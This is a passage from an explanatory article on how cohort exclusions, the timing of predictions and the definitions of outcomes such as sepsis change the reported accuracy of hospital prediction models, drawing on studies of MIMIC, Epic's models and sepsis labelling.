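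In half of the experiments, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. It was usually larger, which suggests that the original teams had applied rules they didn't report. The biggest difference was 11,767 patients, between a published cohort of 10,202 and a rebuilt one of 21,969. Some papers didn't state the minimum length of stay or didn't explain how the team handled readmissions. Others used terms with two possible meanings. A "medical intensive care patient", for example, could be someone in a bed on the medical intensive care unit or someone under the care of its doctors.

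Three teams that predicted death after discharge also reported much lower death rates than Johnson and colleagues found. One of them, Grnarova and colleagues, reported that 12.1% of patients died within a year, compared with 24.6% in the rebuilt cohort. Johnson and colleagues think these teams excluded patients who died in hospital, and perhaps considered the rule too obvious to mention.

An unstated rule like this can change the AUROC considerably. For death within 30 days of discharge, Grnarova and colleagues reported 0.858, while a different model reached 0.959 on the rebuilt cohort. Both models used data from the entire stay. For patients who died in hospital, those data would include their last hours, which makes their deaths easy to predict, so including these patients probably explains part of the difference.

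A reconstructed cohort can be close to the original in size but have a very different death rate. Johnson and colleagues count their reconstruction of the Hug and Szolovits cohort among their most faithful, with 10,696 patients against the original 10,066, and credit the detailed description in Hug's PhD thesis. But the death rate was 17.0% in the original study and 6.35% in the reconstruction, so either the patients or the definition of the outcome must have differed considerably.

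Four of the 38 experiments used the same ready-made set of 4,000 patients from a public competition in 2012. Their published AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.86, compared with 0.74 to 0.96 across all 22 experiments that predicted death in hospital. The four also used the same 48-hour data window, so the shared patients aren't the only reason their results agree, but they are much easier to compare with one another than with the rest.

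Johnson and colleagues' gradient-boosted model equaled or beat the published result in 82% of comparisons, and logistic regression did so in 64%. They attribute much of this to careful data extraction, but acknowledge that imperfect reconstruction confounds the comparison. Their test was also strict, since they didn't contact the original teams, some of which had used an older version of MIMIC with slightly different admission times. Only three of the 28 papers had published their code.

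Researchers later found the same difficulty when replicating studies outside mortality prediction. Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data*, repeated 150 database studies, most of which compared treatments. In 21% of them, the rebuilt cohort was less than half or more than twice the original size. The team also checked the reporting in 250 studies, and only three required no assumptions.

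The treatment effects mostly agreed, and did so about as well in studies where the cohort sizes differed widely. This is less reassuring for prediction models. A treatment effect compares two groups within a cohort, and an extra exclusion may change both groups in much the same way, but the AUROC depends directly on the spread of risk, which the exclusion can alter.

In *Reproducible variability*, Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues gave nine expert teams the same description of a cohort of people taking a type of diabetes drug, and a full day to rebuild it. The organizers supplied the diagnosis and drug codes, so the teams had to interpret only the logic. According to Ostropolets (2022), in *OHDSI Reproducibility Challenge*, all nine teams produced different cohorts and were confident that they had translated the paper correctly. The cohorts ranged from a third of the size of the reference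 version to ten times its size, according to the abstract of *Reproducible variability*, quoted in *Forking paths in medical research! A study with 9 research teams* (2023). On average, a team matched the reference on four of the ten inclusion criteria.

Two recent experiments with AI agents suggest that missing detail causes much of the trouble. *M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rebuild cohorts and clinical variables, mostly from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database. On eight of the 28 tasks, a complete written statement of the clinical rules raised average agreement with the reference by 0.162, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a guide to the database raised it by only another 0.024. Even with such a guide, only 25 of 280 runs across all the tasks passed every check, compared with 13 of 280 without one.

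*VirtualTrialHarness* (2026) reports better results on a smaller problem. After the developers wrote out the database's conventions, their agent system rebuilt eight cohorts exactly from a sample of 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients. But they had developed the instructions on the same eight tasks, so the result doesn't show how the system would handle an unfamiliar paper.

### When a comparison dictates the exclusions

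Researchers sometimes choose a cohort to suit a second model. The Lucerne Cantonal Hospital in Switzerland installed Epic's record system in 2019 and wanted to use its readmission model, which estimates the risk of an unplanned return within 30 days of discharge. Epic developed the model on more than 275,000 stays at 26 US hospitals and reported AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.74. Hwang, Schuepfer and colleagues (2021) compared it with LACE+, a score from Ontario, and SQLape, a Swiss national quality indicator, in *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model, the LACE+ index*.

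To include SQLape, Hwang and colleagues had to use exclusion rules that suited the Swiss setting. They left out patients who died before discharge, lived abroad or went on to further treatment elsewhere, as well as certain transfers within the hospital, and kept only each person's first stay. This reduced 42,381 discharges in 2018 to 28,112. Epic had used different exclusions, leaving out, for example, patients in hospital for medical treatment of cancer, whom the Swiss rules did not exclude. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch was greater for Epic's model than for LACE+, and that it may have lowered the measured accuracy.

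The cohort then shrank again, to the 23,116 patients with enough data to calculate all three scores. On these patients, the AUROC was 0.692 for Epic's model, 0.703 for LACE+ and 0.705 for SQLape. These are the paper's main results, although Epic's model and LACE+ could score all 28,112 patients. In that larger group, their AUROCs were lower, at 0.680 and 0.693.

This change is in the opposite direction from the one in the three-group example. Of the 4,996 patients without a SQLape score, 134 (2.7%) came back within 30 days, compared with 5.1% of those who had one, so removing a low-risk group raised the AUROC slightly. Both models may have ranked these patients poorly, in which case removing them took away more errors than easy successes. The change is small and the confidence intervals overlap, but it isn't safe to assume from the event rate alone whether a change in case mix will raise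 or lower the AUROC.

All three models scored the same patients in the main comparison, which is better than comparing Epic's 0.692 with a figure from another hospital. SQLape still had an advantage because its developers had used data from 49 Swiss hospitals, including Lucerne, and its requirements had shaped the cohort. Even so, its lead over Epic's model was not statistically significant.

The comparison with Epic's original range is harder to interpret. The readmission rate in Epic's development data was 16.9%, more than three times the Lucerne rate, and Hwang and colleagues also used a simpler definition of an unplanned readmission and counted only returns to the same hospital. The effect of patient selection is easier to see with LACE+, because its outcome was the same as in Ontario and its exclusions were similar. Without a component that exists only in Canada, its AUROC had been 0.743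 in Ontario, 0.04 higher than in Lucerne. In Ontario, 14.0% of patients had had an urgent admission in the previous year, compared with 1.7% in Lucerne. The rule that kept only first stays probably contributed to that difference, and it reduced the variation between patients that LACE+ could use to predict readmission.

Epic's model was also poorly calibrated in Lucerne, where the average predicted risk was 8.3% but 5.1% of patients returned. As the three-group example shows, a change in the mix of low-risk and high-risk patients can't cause this gap on its own. The exclusions could still have contributed if they selected patients by something the model doesn't use, such as where they went after discharge. The narrower count of readmissions could also explain some of the gap, as could a real difference in how often similar patients return to hospital in the two countries.

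### When a narrow cohort is the right one

Restricting the evaluation to certain patients makes sense when a hospital wants to rank patients within intensive care, because a high AUROC across the whole hospital could mislead it about how well a model does there. In the three-group example, including the 800 low-risk patients raises the AUROC by 0.15. If doctors would never have considered those patients for the treatment in question, the AUROC without them, 0.695, is the less misleading figure.

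This argument holds if the hospital can identify the same patients when the model makes its prediction and will use the model only for them. Johnson and colleagues removed stays under four hours because predicting death is of little use for patients such as those briefly in the unit to prepare for surgery. That exclusion is reasonable for a model that produces its first score after four hours, but it removes patients whom a model used on arrival would have scored.

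The early warning score study partly meets the condition. The newer version, NEWS2, includes changes for patients with a type of respiratory failure, so the researchers were right to analyse that group separately. Among 48,898 admissions at risk of this failure, the AUROC for death within 24 hours was 0.881 for the old version and 0.860 for the new one. Both figures were 0.019 lower among the 1,394 with documented respiratory failure. But the researchers used diagnosis codes to find the larger group, and a nurse choosing between the two versions at the bedside would have to identify those patients some other way.

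Lucerne's rules mostly pass the first part of the test, because staff know on the morning of discharge whether a patient is alive, where they live and usually where they are going next. It is less clear that the rules pass the second part. Software could easily restrict the model to first stays, but a hospital trying to prevent readmissions is unlikely to want to ignore patients who keep coming back.

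## How does the timing of predictions change the figure?

Researchers who include the same patients can still get different results if they use scores from different times. The man with pneumonia arrived at eight in the evening and moved to intensive care at two the next afternoon. One researcher might use his score from midnight, four hours after he arrived. Another might use all of his 72 or so scores. A third might count back 12 hours from the transfer and use his score from two in the morning. Each could report the result as the model's accuracy in predicting a move to intensive care.

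### Three ways to choose the moment

The simplest design gives every patient one score at the same point in the stay, such as admission, 24 hours later or discharge. This suits a decision that staff make once. *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model* (Major and Aphinyanaphongs, 2020) describes a model at NYU Langone Health in New York that estimates the risk of death within 60 days. In live use, it produced a score a median of 1.3 minutes after admission.

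A fixed prediction time also limits which data a model may use. *Machine learning prediction of sepsis in paralytic ileus using interpretable clinical models*, a study of patients whose bowel had stopped moving, used only data from the first 12 hours after admission. Many teams do not keep to this limit. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* rated 12 of 13 reports at high risk of bias in their predictors, mainly because models meant for use around admission or catheter insertion relied on information that becomes available only later. Seven final models used the number of days the catheter stayed in, which is unknown at insertion. In one study, this was 21 days for patients who developed an infection and 7 days for the others.

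In a second design, the model scores each patient repeatedly during the stay, and each score gets its own label. Most bedside warning systems work this way, which produces far more negative labels than positive ones.

The remaining design counts back from the outcome. For example, the researcher finds when each patient developed sepsis and scores the patient as of 12 hours earlier. *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021) lists 19 published models for sepsis or septic shock, nine of which used some version of this design.

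Patients without the outcome have no onset to count back from, so the researcher has to choose another time. Some teams pick a random time in the stay. Khoshnevisan and colleagues, who predicted septic shock, used the last recorded time, when many patients are presumably about to go home. It is much easier to tell those patients from people about to develop septic shock than to identify which patient on a ward will develop it next.

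Some papers don't define a prediction time. The review *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* makes this criticism of a 2024 mortality model for children with respiratory disease. Without a prediction time, readers can't tell whether the model predicted deaths or detected them as they happened.

### Why counting back needs knowledge of the future

A result for "12 hours before onset" describes how the model performs at a moment that staff can identify only afterwards. For example, if a man with pneumonia goes to intensive care at 2 p.m., nobody could have known at 2 a.m. that he was 12 hours away from it.

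In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis. Twelve hours before onset, the model flags 40 of them, and at any given moment it also flags 10% of those who never develop sepsis. A researcher who counts back from onset scores each patient once and finds 40 true alerts and 95 false ones, a PPV of 30%. On the ward, the software scores everyone every 12 hours. If the 950 patients without sepsis stay for four days, they receive 7,600 scores and trigger 760 false alerts. The PPV is then 5%, even before counting any alerts that the 50 patients with sepsis triggered too early. The model and its false-alarm rate per score are the same in both calculations.

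Choosing training data by counting back from the event also affects what a model learns. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, call this problem temporal bias. A case-control study compares people who had an event with people who did not. When researchers take data on the first group from a set period before the event, the data cover only one stage of the event's development, usually a late one. The model learns the signs of that stage and can miss people at an earlier one.

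Yuan and colleagues demonstrated this with childbirth because the course of pregnancy is familiar. From US insurance claims for 2015, they took 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and 30,000 women of similar age and location who did not. They trained models on one month of records from three months before the birth, when the women in the first group were well into pregnancy. These models did well on test data chosen in the same way, but they did far worse when the team used them to predict from January records who would give birth that year.

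Accuracy collapsed mostly because the models missed births. Women who gave birth in October, November or December were at most newly pregnant in January, and the models predicted with high confidence that they would not give birth. Models trained on January records had intermediate accuracy, and their predictions for the late births were appropriately uncertain. Using a more sophisticated algorithm didn't help, since the neural network did better than logistic regression on the counted-back test but worse on the January test.

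Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that pregnancy is an extreme case because it starts abruptly. They also looked at conditions that may develop gradually. Other researchers had linked heart attacks to a blood protein called lipoprotein(a), using samples taken at the time of the attack. Yuan and colleagues simulated what a study would have found using samples from random earlier moments. If levels had risen gradually before the attack, the association would have been 17% to 64% of its published size. Nobody had measured those earlier levels, so this range depends on the assumed shape of the rise.

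The length of the period before the event can also change the result. One study that covered a year of olive oil consumption found a protective effect against heart attacks, but another that covered two years did not. Yuan and colleagues simulated both designs with data on nearly 100,000 nurses, and the effect weakened as the period grew longer. With two years, only 41% of the simulated studies found a significant effect.

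### The size of the effect in hospital records

Lauritsen and colleagues compared the designs on one set of records, covering 19,976 hospital stays from the area around Horsens, Denmark. Of these stays, 6.25% involved sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition. They trained five kinds of algorithm under four designs, each time using the previous 12 hours of vital signs and blood tests. The table gives the AUROC for three of the algorithms. Extra trees averages many randomized decision trees, and XGBoost is a gradient-boosted tree method.

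| When the model made predictions | Positive to negative labels | Extra trees | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before onset, or at a random time for patients without sepsis | 1:15 | 0.906 | 0.777 | 0.752 |
| Every 6 hours | 1:750 | 0.566 | 0.756 | 0.703 |
| Every 6 hours, once the SOFA score was above 0 | 1:483 | 0.593 | 0.747 | 0.684 |
| Whenever staff recorded an early warning score | 1:244 | 0.719 | 0.779 | 0.735 |

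Counting back gave the highest AUROC in the study, 0.906, while the best results for the other designs were 0.756, 0.747 and 0.779. The effect varied a great deal between algorithms. Compared with predicting every six hours, counting back added 0.34 for extra trees but only 0.02 for XGBoost, so the gap of about 0.15 between the best results is not a general estimate of its effect. Each design changed the training data as well as the test data, and extra trees may have learned badly when only one label in 751 was positive.

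The XGBoost model trained by counting back also learned to treat high oxygen saturation as a sign of sepsis, which Lauritsen and colleagues call plainly wrong. The three other designs did not produce this pattern. An AUROC would not have revealed the error, because the test data came from the same design and probably contained the same distortion.

Predicting whenever staff recorded an early warning score has an advantage because staff had just measured the patient, so vital signs were almost always present. Under the other designs, each vital sign was missing from more than a third of the samples. Staff also check some patients more often than others, so the timing of these predictions already reflects their judgement.

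The comparison by Lauritsen and colleagues does not show how a model trained by counting back would perform on the patients a hospital actually admits. Major, Jethani and Aphinyanaphongs (2020), in *Estimating real-world performance of a predictive model*, tested this at NYU Langone with 98,946 candidate admissions from 2013 to 2016. Their outcome was death or the start of hospice care within a year.

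For one model, the researchers counted back from each patient's death or last recorded contact and kept only the admission closest to 12 months earlier, which left 23,579 admissions. For the other, they started from each admission and looked forward a year, which kept 92,148. Both models were random forests, another method that averages many decision trees, and used the same kinds of data. The researchers then tested both models on the same 17,868 admissions from 2017.

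| Test data | AUROC, counting back | AUROC, counting forward |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the development period | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| New patients in 2016 | 0.854 | 0.903 |
| Admissions in 2017 | 0.832 | 0.883 |

The two models looked almost equally good on the random samples. A team that had trained its model by counting back and tested it only on those samples would have expected an AUROC of about 0.90 and got 0.83 the following year. The AUROC of the model trained by counting forward fell by only 0.02.

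The gap of 0.05 in 2017 cannot be attributed to timing alone, because the two models were trained on different amounts of data. Counting back discards so many admissions that its training data contained only 732 deaths, compared with 4,913 for counting forward, and a model trained on more deaths would be expected to do better. Major and colleagues also credit the larger sample. They could have separated the two effects by training the forward model on a random subset with 732 deaths.

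The 2017 test set also differed from real use, because the team dropped any of that year's 29,382 admissions whose outcome after a year was unknown. Hospitals are more likely to lose track of survivors than of people who die in their care, so this probably helps explain why the death rate was 13.7% in the test set and 8.5% across all five years. Both models were tested on the same patients, so the comparison between them still holds, but neither AUROC is exactly what the hospital would have got in practice.

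Yuan and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the problem. Researchers can start from a date that anyone could identify at the time, such as an admission or a birthday. They can take many periods from each patient's history, including ones long before the event. If they must count back from the event, they can vary the interval at random, provided it reaches back far enough to cover the whole development of the disease.

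### Scoring each prediction or each stay

Using repeated scores avoids the need to know the future, but the researcher still has to decide whether to count each score or each stay. In the Boston-area study, Epic's second sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.86 by one method and 0.62 by the other. The results differ partly because a longer stay gives a model more chances to raise an alert.

Suppose a patient without the outcome has a 2% chance of a false alert each day, independently of other days. Specificity counted by day is then 98%, however long patients stay. The chance of having no false alert during an n-day stay is 0.98ⁿ, so specificity counted by stay is 96% at a hospital where everyone stays two days and 67% at one where everyone stays 20, which would make the same model look far worse at the second hospital. In practice the gap would be smaller, because false alerts cluster in certain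 patients. A patient with a permanently fast pulse may trigger one every day, while another patient never does.

Differences in length of stay can give even a useless model a high AUROC. For example, software could assign each patient a random number every day, and a researcher could keep the highest number from each stay. If a patient with the outcome stays m days and a patient without it stays n days, they have m + n numbers in total, each equally likely to be the highest. The patient with the outcome therefore ranks higher with probability m/(m + n). If patients with the outcome stay 20 days and the rest stay two, the AUROC is 20/22, or about 0.91.

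The bias reverses if the researcher stops counting predictions once the outcome occurs. When the outcome occurs on day two and patients without it stay 20 days, the same random numbers give an AUROC of 0.09.

Counting every score separately avoids this but gives more weight to long stays. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a similar bias, in which patients who live longer contribute more test results. The researchers limited this bias by capping the number of sequences from each patient.

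Treating repeated scores as independent also makes a result look far more certain than it is. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* reports a live test with 109,913 predictions for 445 patients, almost 250 each on average. The AUROC was 86.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86.8% to 86.9%. An interval that narrow would require about 110,000 separate patients. With one score for each of the 445 patients, 196 of whom had an adverse event, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 83% to 90% for the same AUROC. Researchers can get a more realistic interval by resampling whole patients instead of single predictions.

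Some teams have tried to count alerts as staff experience them, which gives a ward manager more useful results than an AUROC. Lauritsen and colleagues describe several of these methods. Futoma and colleagues counted an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within 48 hours, so an alert three days early was a false alarm. Hyland and colleagues silenced repeat alarms for a set period, then compared the share of events detected with the rate of false alarms. Bedoya and colleagues fixed the number of alerts per hour and counted how many sepsis cases the model found early each day.

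### One model with three cut-offs

The researcher must also decide when to stop counting scores. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this choice in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, keeping the model, hospital and patients the same. They studied version 1 of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine, where the 2021 evaluation had found an AUROC of 0.63.

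The cohort included 77,582 adult stays between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%), under a definition that combined the CDC's surveillance criteria with Medicare's SEP-1 criteria. The model produced a score every 20 minutes. Kamran and colleagues took the highest score before the cut-off in each stay and, like the hospital, counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

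They used three cut-offs for which scores to count. The first included every score up to discharge. The second excluded scores after the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The strictest also excluded scores after the first sign that a clinician was responding to possible sepsis, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

| Scores included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
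|---|---|---|---|
| All scores to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before sepsis criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

With the strictest cut-off, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, the same rate as in the whole cohort, so an alert gave staff no information about who would develop it. The published percentages also imply that the number of stays with false alerts remained roughly 15,000 as the cut-off became stricter, while the number of flagged patients with sepsis fell from about 2,980 to 1,430 and then to 750.

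The strictest cut-off makes a difference because in 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. The most common first order was a lactate test (47%), followed by antibiotics (24%) and blood cultures (20%). Kamran and colleagues also tried each kind of order as the cut-off on its own. Stopping at the blood culture order lowered the AUROC to 0.53, while stopping at the order for fluids left it at 0.61.

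The model may have done worse before treatment because it relied on clinicians' orders. But scores from early in a stay are also based on less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues checked this in two ways.

The researchers divided the patients with sepsis into five groups by the number of orders at the first sign of treatment, and compared each group with all the patients without sepsis. In every group, the model did worse on predictions made before treatment than on those made before the sepsis criteria were met, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. The gap narrowed as the number of orders grew.

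They also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for those made before treatment. Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. The extra 0.06 is the best available estimate of how much Epic's model depended on clinicians' actions, but it is rough because nursing scores can also reflect a nurse's concern about a patient.

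Length of stay may also have contributed to the falling AUROC. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours and met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. For a pair of patients with these median times, random scores would give an AUROC of 268/354, or 0.76, when every score counts, and 5/91, or 0.05, when counting stops at the sepsis criteria. Real scores from one patient resemble each other, so the true effect must be much smaller. But it is in the same direction as the drop from 0.87 to 0.62, and it may explain how an AUROC could fall below 0.5. The AUROC of 0.47 does not show that the model ranks patients with sepsis below those without it at any given hour.

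The PPV and sensitivity are easier to interpret. The model flagged one in five patients with sepsis before any sign of treatment. The other four in five were either flagged only after a clinician had acted or they had met the sepsis criteria, or never flagged.

### How clinicians' suspicion gets into the data

Clinicians often act on a suspicion, and the record shows those actions, before they write down a diagnosis. Suppose a doctor sees the man with pneumonia at eleven, thinks he looks worse than his numbers and orders a lactate test. The order reaches the record immediately and the result an hour later. A model that uses the order as a predictor will raise his score before anyone knows his lactate level. Leaving out orders doesn't entirely solve this, because the presence of a lactate result also shows that somebody ordered the test.

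The timing of a test can be informative too. Hospitals collect routine blood samples early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round, so a sample taken at three in the afternoon more likely means that someone was worried about the patient. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the hour of a test order predicts death, sometimes better than the test result does.

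Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could predict patients' risk from clinicians' actions. They used billing records for 42.9 million admissions at 973 US hospitals. These records list what staff did, such as a chest X-ray, two troponin tests (for heart damage) or a dose of aspirin, but contain no vital signs or test results. The model also used demographic and admission details, and it made its prediction at the end of the first calendar day.

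| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The figures for full records come from an earlier study by Rajkomar and colleagues, with different patients at two hospitals, so the differences between the columns don't measure the value of vital signs and test results. The billing model was also at a disadvantage because it had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11:30 at night. Still, it reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death without any blood pressure readings, so a similar AUROC from a full-record model is weak evidence that the model detected anything clinicians had missed.

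A model that depends on clinicians' actions may also mislead them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues give the example of a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition and gets a normal result. The doctor rules the condition out, but the model may still rate the patient as high risk because the doctor ordered the test.

This dependence is a particular problem when a model moves to another hospital, because the same order can mean something different there. Suppose that 5% of patients have sepsis at both Hospital A and Hospital B. At Hospital A, doctors order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, and they order it for 60% of patients with sepsis and 5% of those without. Hospital B has a protocol that requires the test for many more patients, so 90% of patients with sepsis and 50% of the rest are tested. A patient with a lactate order has a 39% chance of sepsis at Hospital A and a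 9% chance at Hospital B. Used alone as a predictor, the order has an AUROC of 0.78 at A and 0.70 at B. A model developed at A would overestimate the risk of many patients at B, even though sepsis is equally common at both hospitals.

Real hospitals differ in this way. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, an article on the reuse of laboratory data, contrasts first-line care with academic hospitals. Doctors in first-line care often follow protocols to rule out serious disease, so they order a limited range of tests and get many normal results. Specialists order more unusual tests after the standard ones have failed to give an answer, and they get many abnormal results. Albu and colleagues also note that hospital procedures affect which data staff collect.

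Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that differences in doctors' behavior could explain why models need retraining at each hospital. Their results offer some indirect support. A model trained only on heart attack patients predicted those patients' outcomes better than a model trained on all patients, perhaps because an order is easier to interpret when all the patients have the same condition. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing hospitals with different ordering habits.

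Researchers can check how much a model depends on such habits by training it with and without the predictors that clinicians control. The paralytic ileus study, for example, left treatments out of its main model, then added antibiotics, ventilation and other early interventions in a separate analysis. The review of pediatric intensive care models also recommends testing whether performance depends on local habits, such as when doctors order cultures or antibiotics.

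### Alerts after the first suspicion

Dropping every score after the first order may be too strict. A lactate test shows that a doctor has thought of sepsis, but the patient may still be waiting for treatment, which an alert could speed up. Among the Michigan patients with sepsis who had an order for antibiotics, a quarter had the order placed at least 54 minutes after they met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues found no antibiotic order for 24% of all patients with sepsis.

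One of Kamran and colleagues' additional analyses comes close to testing this argument. They ignored the diagnostic orders and counted every score up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, including scores from after a lactate test or blood culture. The AUROC was 0.55, compared with 0.49 when they stopped at the first diagnostic order. The model did slightly better with the later scores included, but still not much better than guessing. They also cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when their hospital used Epic's model.

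The argument is stronger when clinicians already know that a patient is very ill but have not acted on it. In the 60-day study at NYU Langone, hospital doctors reviewed 95 patients and expected 74 to benefit from supportive care, which aims at comfort and quality of life. Many of those 74 were not yet receiving it. The doctors could probably have identified them without a model, but a score at admission gave someone a reason to bring up supportive care.

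After a certain point, a score can't help the patient. Albu and colleagues give the example of predicting death as staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care. The prediction will nearly always be correct, but everyone at the bedside already knows the outcome.

Hospitals can also use predictions that aren't ahead of the doctors. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues mention staffing, planning and estimating how ill the current inpatients are as a group. A manager who wants to know how many beds the intensive care unit will need tomorrow doesn't need to know whether a score reflects a patient's blood pressure or a doctor's worry about it. But the 0.87 from Michigan is not a reliable guide even for this manager, because it uses each patient's highest score up to discharge, which nobody knows until the patient is leaving.

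## How do outcome definitions and coding change the figure?

Researchers have to work out which patients had sepsis from entries such as blood tests, drug orders and billing codes, because no single field in a hospital record is conclusive. They identify different patients depending on the definition they use. At Mass General Brigham, changing only the definition changed the AUROC of Epic's second sepsis model from 0.85 to 0.94. Defining kidney injury, readmission and even death raises similar problems.

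### Four ways to label sepsis

To apply Sepsis-3 to stored records, researchers usually look for a two-point rise in the SOFA score, which gives up to four points for each of six organ systems. They usually also require a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) and antibiotics, which together suggest that a doctor suspected infection.

The CDC designed its surveillance definition, the Adult Sepsis Event, for automated use on electronic records. According to Medical Algorithms' *CDC eSOFA for an Adult Sepsis Event (ASE)*, it requires a blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics starting within two days of the culture, and dysfunction of at least one organ system in the same period. Rhee, Jentzsch and colleagues used similar criteria in *Variation in identifying sepsis and organ dysfunction*. Their signs of organ dysfunction included mechanical ventilation, drugs to raise blood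 pressure and a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

SEP-1, Medicare's quality measure for sepsis, still follows a definition from 2001, according to *Sepsis in silico* (Al-Sultani, Inglis and colleagues, 2025). A patient must have a suspected infection, two signs of body-wide inflammation (such as fever or a fast pulse) and one sign of organ dysfunction (such as a creatinine above 2.0 mg/dL), all within six hours. Guidance from the Quality Reporting Center says that a doctor's note of a possible infection counts as a suspected infection. *Agreement of claims-based methods for identifying sepsis with clinical criteria* explains that official use of SEP-1 also depends on billing codes, because Medicare identifies cases by their discharge diagnoses. Researchers who apply the clinical criteria to every stay therefore get a different group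 of patients.

Billing codes are the easiest of the four to use, but researchers define sepsis from them in different ways. Some count only codes that name sepsis (explicit codes). Others also count stays that have one code for infection and another for organ dysfunction (implicit coding). The review *Validity of administrative data in recording sepsis* found 38 code-based definitions, which drew on more than 130 codes. Another review, *Differences in reported sepsis incidence according to study design*, found lists that ranged from one code to more than 1,200. So knowing that Epic reportedly counted sepsis by billing codes isn't enough to tell which definition it used.

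The same blood test can meet one definition and fail another. Suppose an infected patient's creatinine rises from 0.8 to 1.7 mg/dL, and the patient has no other organ problem. The rise meets the CDC's criterion because the value has more than doubled, but 1.7 is below SEP-1's limit of 2.0, and the rise adds only one SOFA point. If another such patient's creatinine rises from 1.5 to 2.1, it counts as organ dysfunction under SEP-1 but not under the other two definitions.

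All four labels depend on somebody having suspected an infection. If nobody did, there will probably be no cultures, antibiotics, note or code, and the patient counts as free of sepsis. If a model correctly flags sepsis in such a patient, the alert counts as a false alarm.

### The same patients under several definitions

*Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* (2021) applied five definitions of sepsis to the same 286,759 stays by nonsurgical adult patients at a hospital in St. Louis. Sepsis-1, the oldest, requires only a suspected infection and two signs of inflammation.

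| Definition | Share of stays | Hours from admission to onset | Died in hospital | Had a sepsis code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-1 | 11.3% | 2.9 | 13.6% | 37.4% |
| Sepsis-3 | 7.5% | 4.1 | 18.8% | 40.1% |
| Billing codes | 7.2% | not recorded | 20.4% | all |
| SEP-1 criteria | 4.8% | 7.6 | 22.5% | 48.5% |
| CDC surveillance definition | 4.4% | 4.6 | 24.1% | 54.5% |

Sepsis-3 and the billing codes gave almost the same rate but identified different groups of patients, since only 40% of the Sepsis-3 patients had a sepsis code. The 7,763 patients who met both the Sepsis-3 and CDC definitions made up 62% of the CDC cases and 36% of the Sepsis-3 cases. About half of the patients who met the SEP-1 criteria had no sepsis code, so Medicare's own selection would probably have missed most of these uncoded patients.

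A model with 60% sensitivity and 85% specificity would have a PPV of 16% at the CDC's rate and 34% at the Sepsis-1 rate. The narrower definitions also selected sicker patients, which would change sensitivity too.

The same pattern appears in intensive care. *A Comparative Analysis of Sepsis Identification Methods in an Electronic Database* (2018) compared definitions in 11,791 intensive care admissions in Boston. Sepsis-3 classified 49.1% of them as sepsis, the CDC definition 31.9% and explicit codes 9.0%. Of the Sepsis-3 patients, 14.5% died in hospital, compared with 30.1% of those with explicit codes. *Defining Posttraumatic Sepsis for Population-Level Research* found sepsis in 23% of injured patients by automated clinical criteria, 17% by billing codes and 4% by national trauma registry records. Agreement between the three methods was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

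At Mass General Brigham, the CDC definition gave the lowest AUROC and SEP-1 gave the highest. In St. Louis, the CDC definition had selected the fewest patients and the ones most likely to die, so this result doesn't fit well with the idea that a narrow definition raises the AUROC because very sick patients are easier to tell apart from the rest. SEP-1 perhaps gave the highest AUROC because its signs of inflammation are among the measurements a sepsis model uses.

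### Three readings of Sepsis-3

Sepsis-3 doesn't specify when sepsis begins, so researchers using the same definition can still choose different onset times. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, tested three definitions of onset that other teams had used: the rise in the SOFA score, the suspicion of infection, or whichever came first.

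Suppose a blood sample taken at nine shows that the man with pneumonia has gained two SOFA points, and a doctor takes cultures and starts antibiotics at midnight. If suspicion of infection marks the onset, his sepsis began at midnight, and an alert at eleven came an hour before onset. Under the other two interpretations, it began at nine, and the same alert came two hours after onset.

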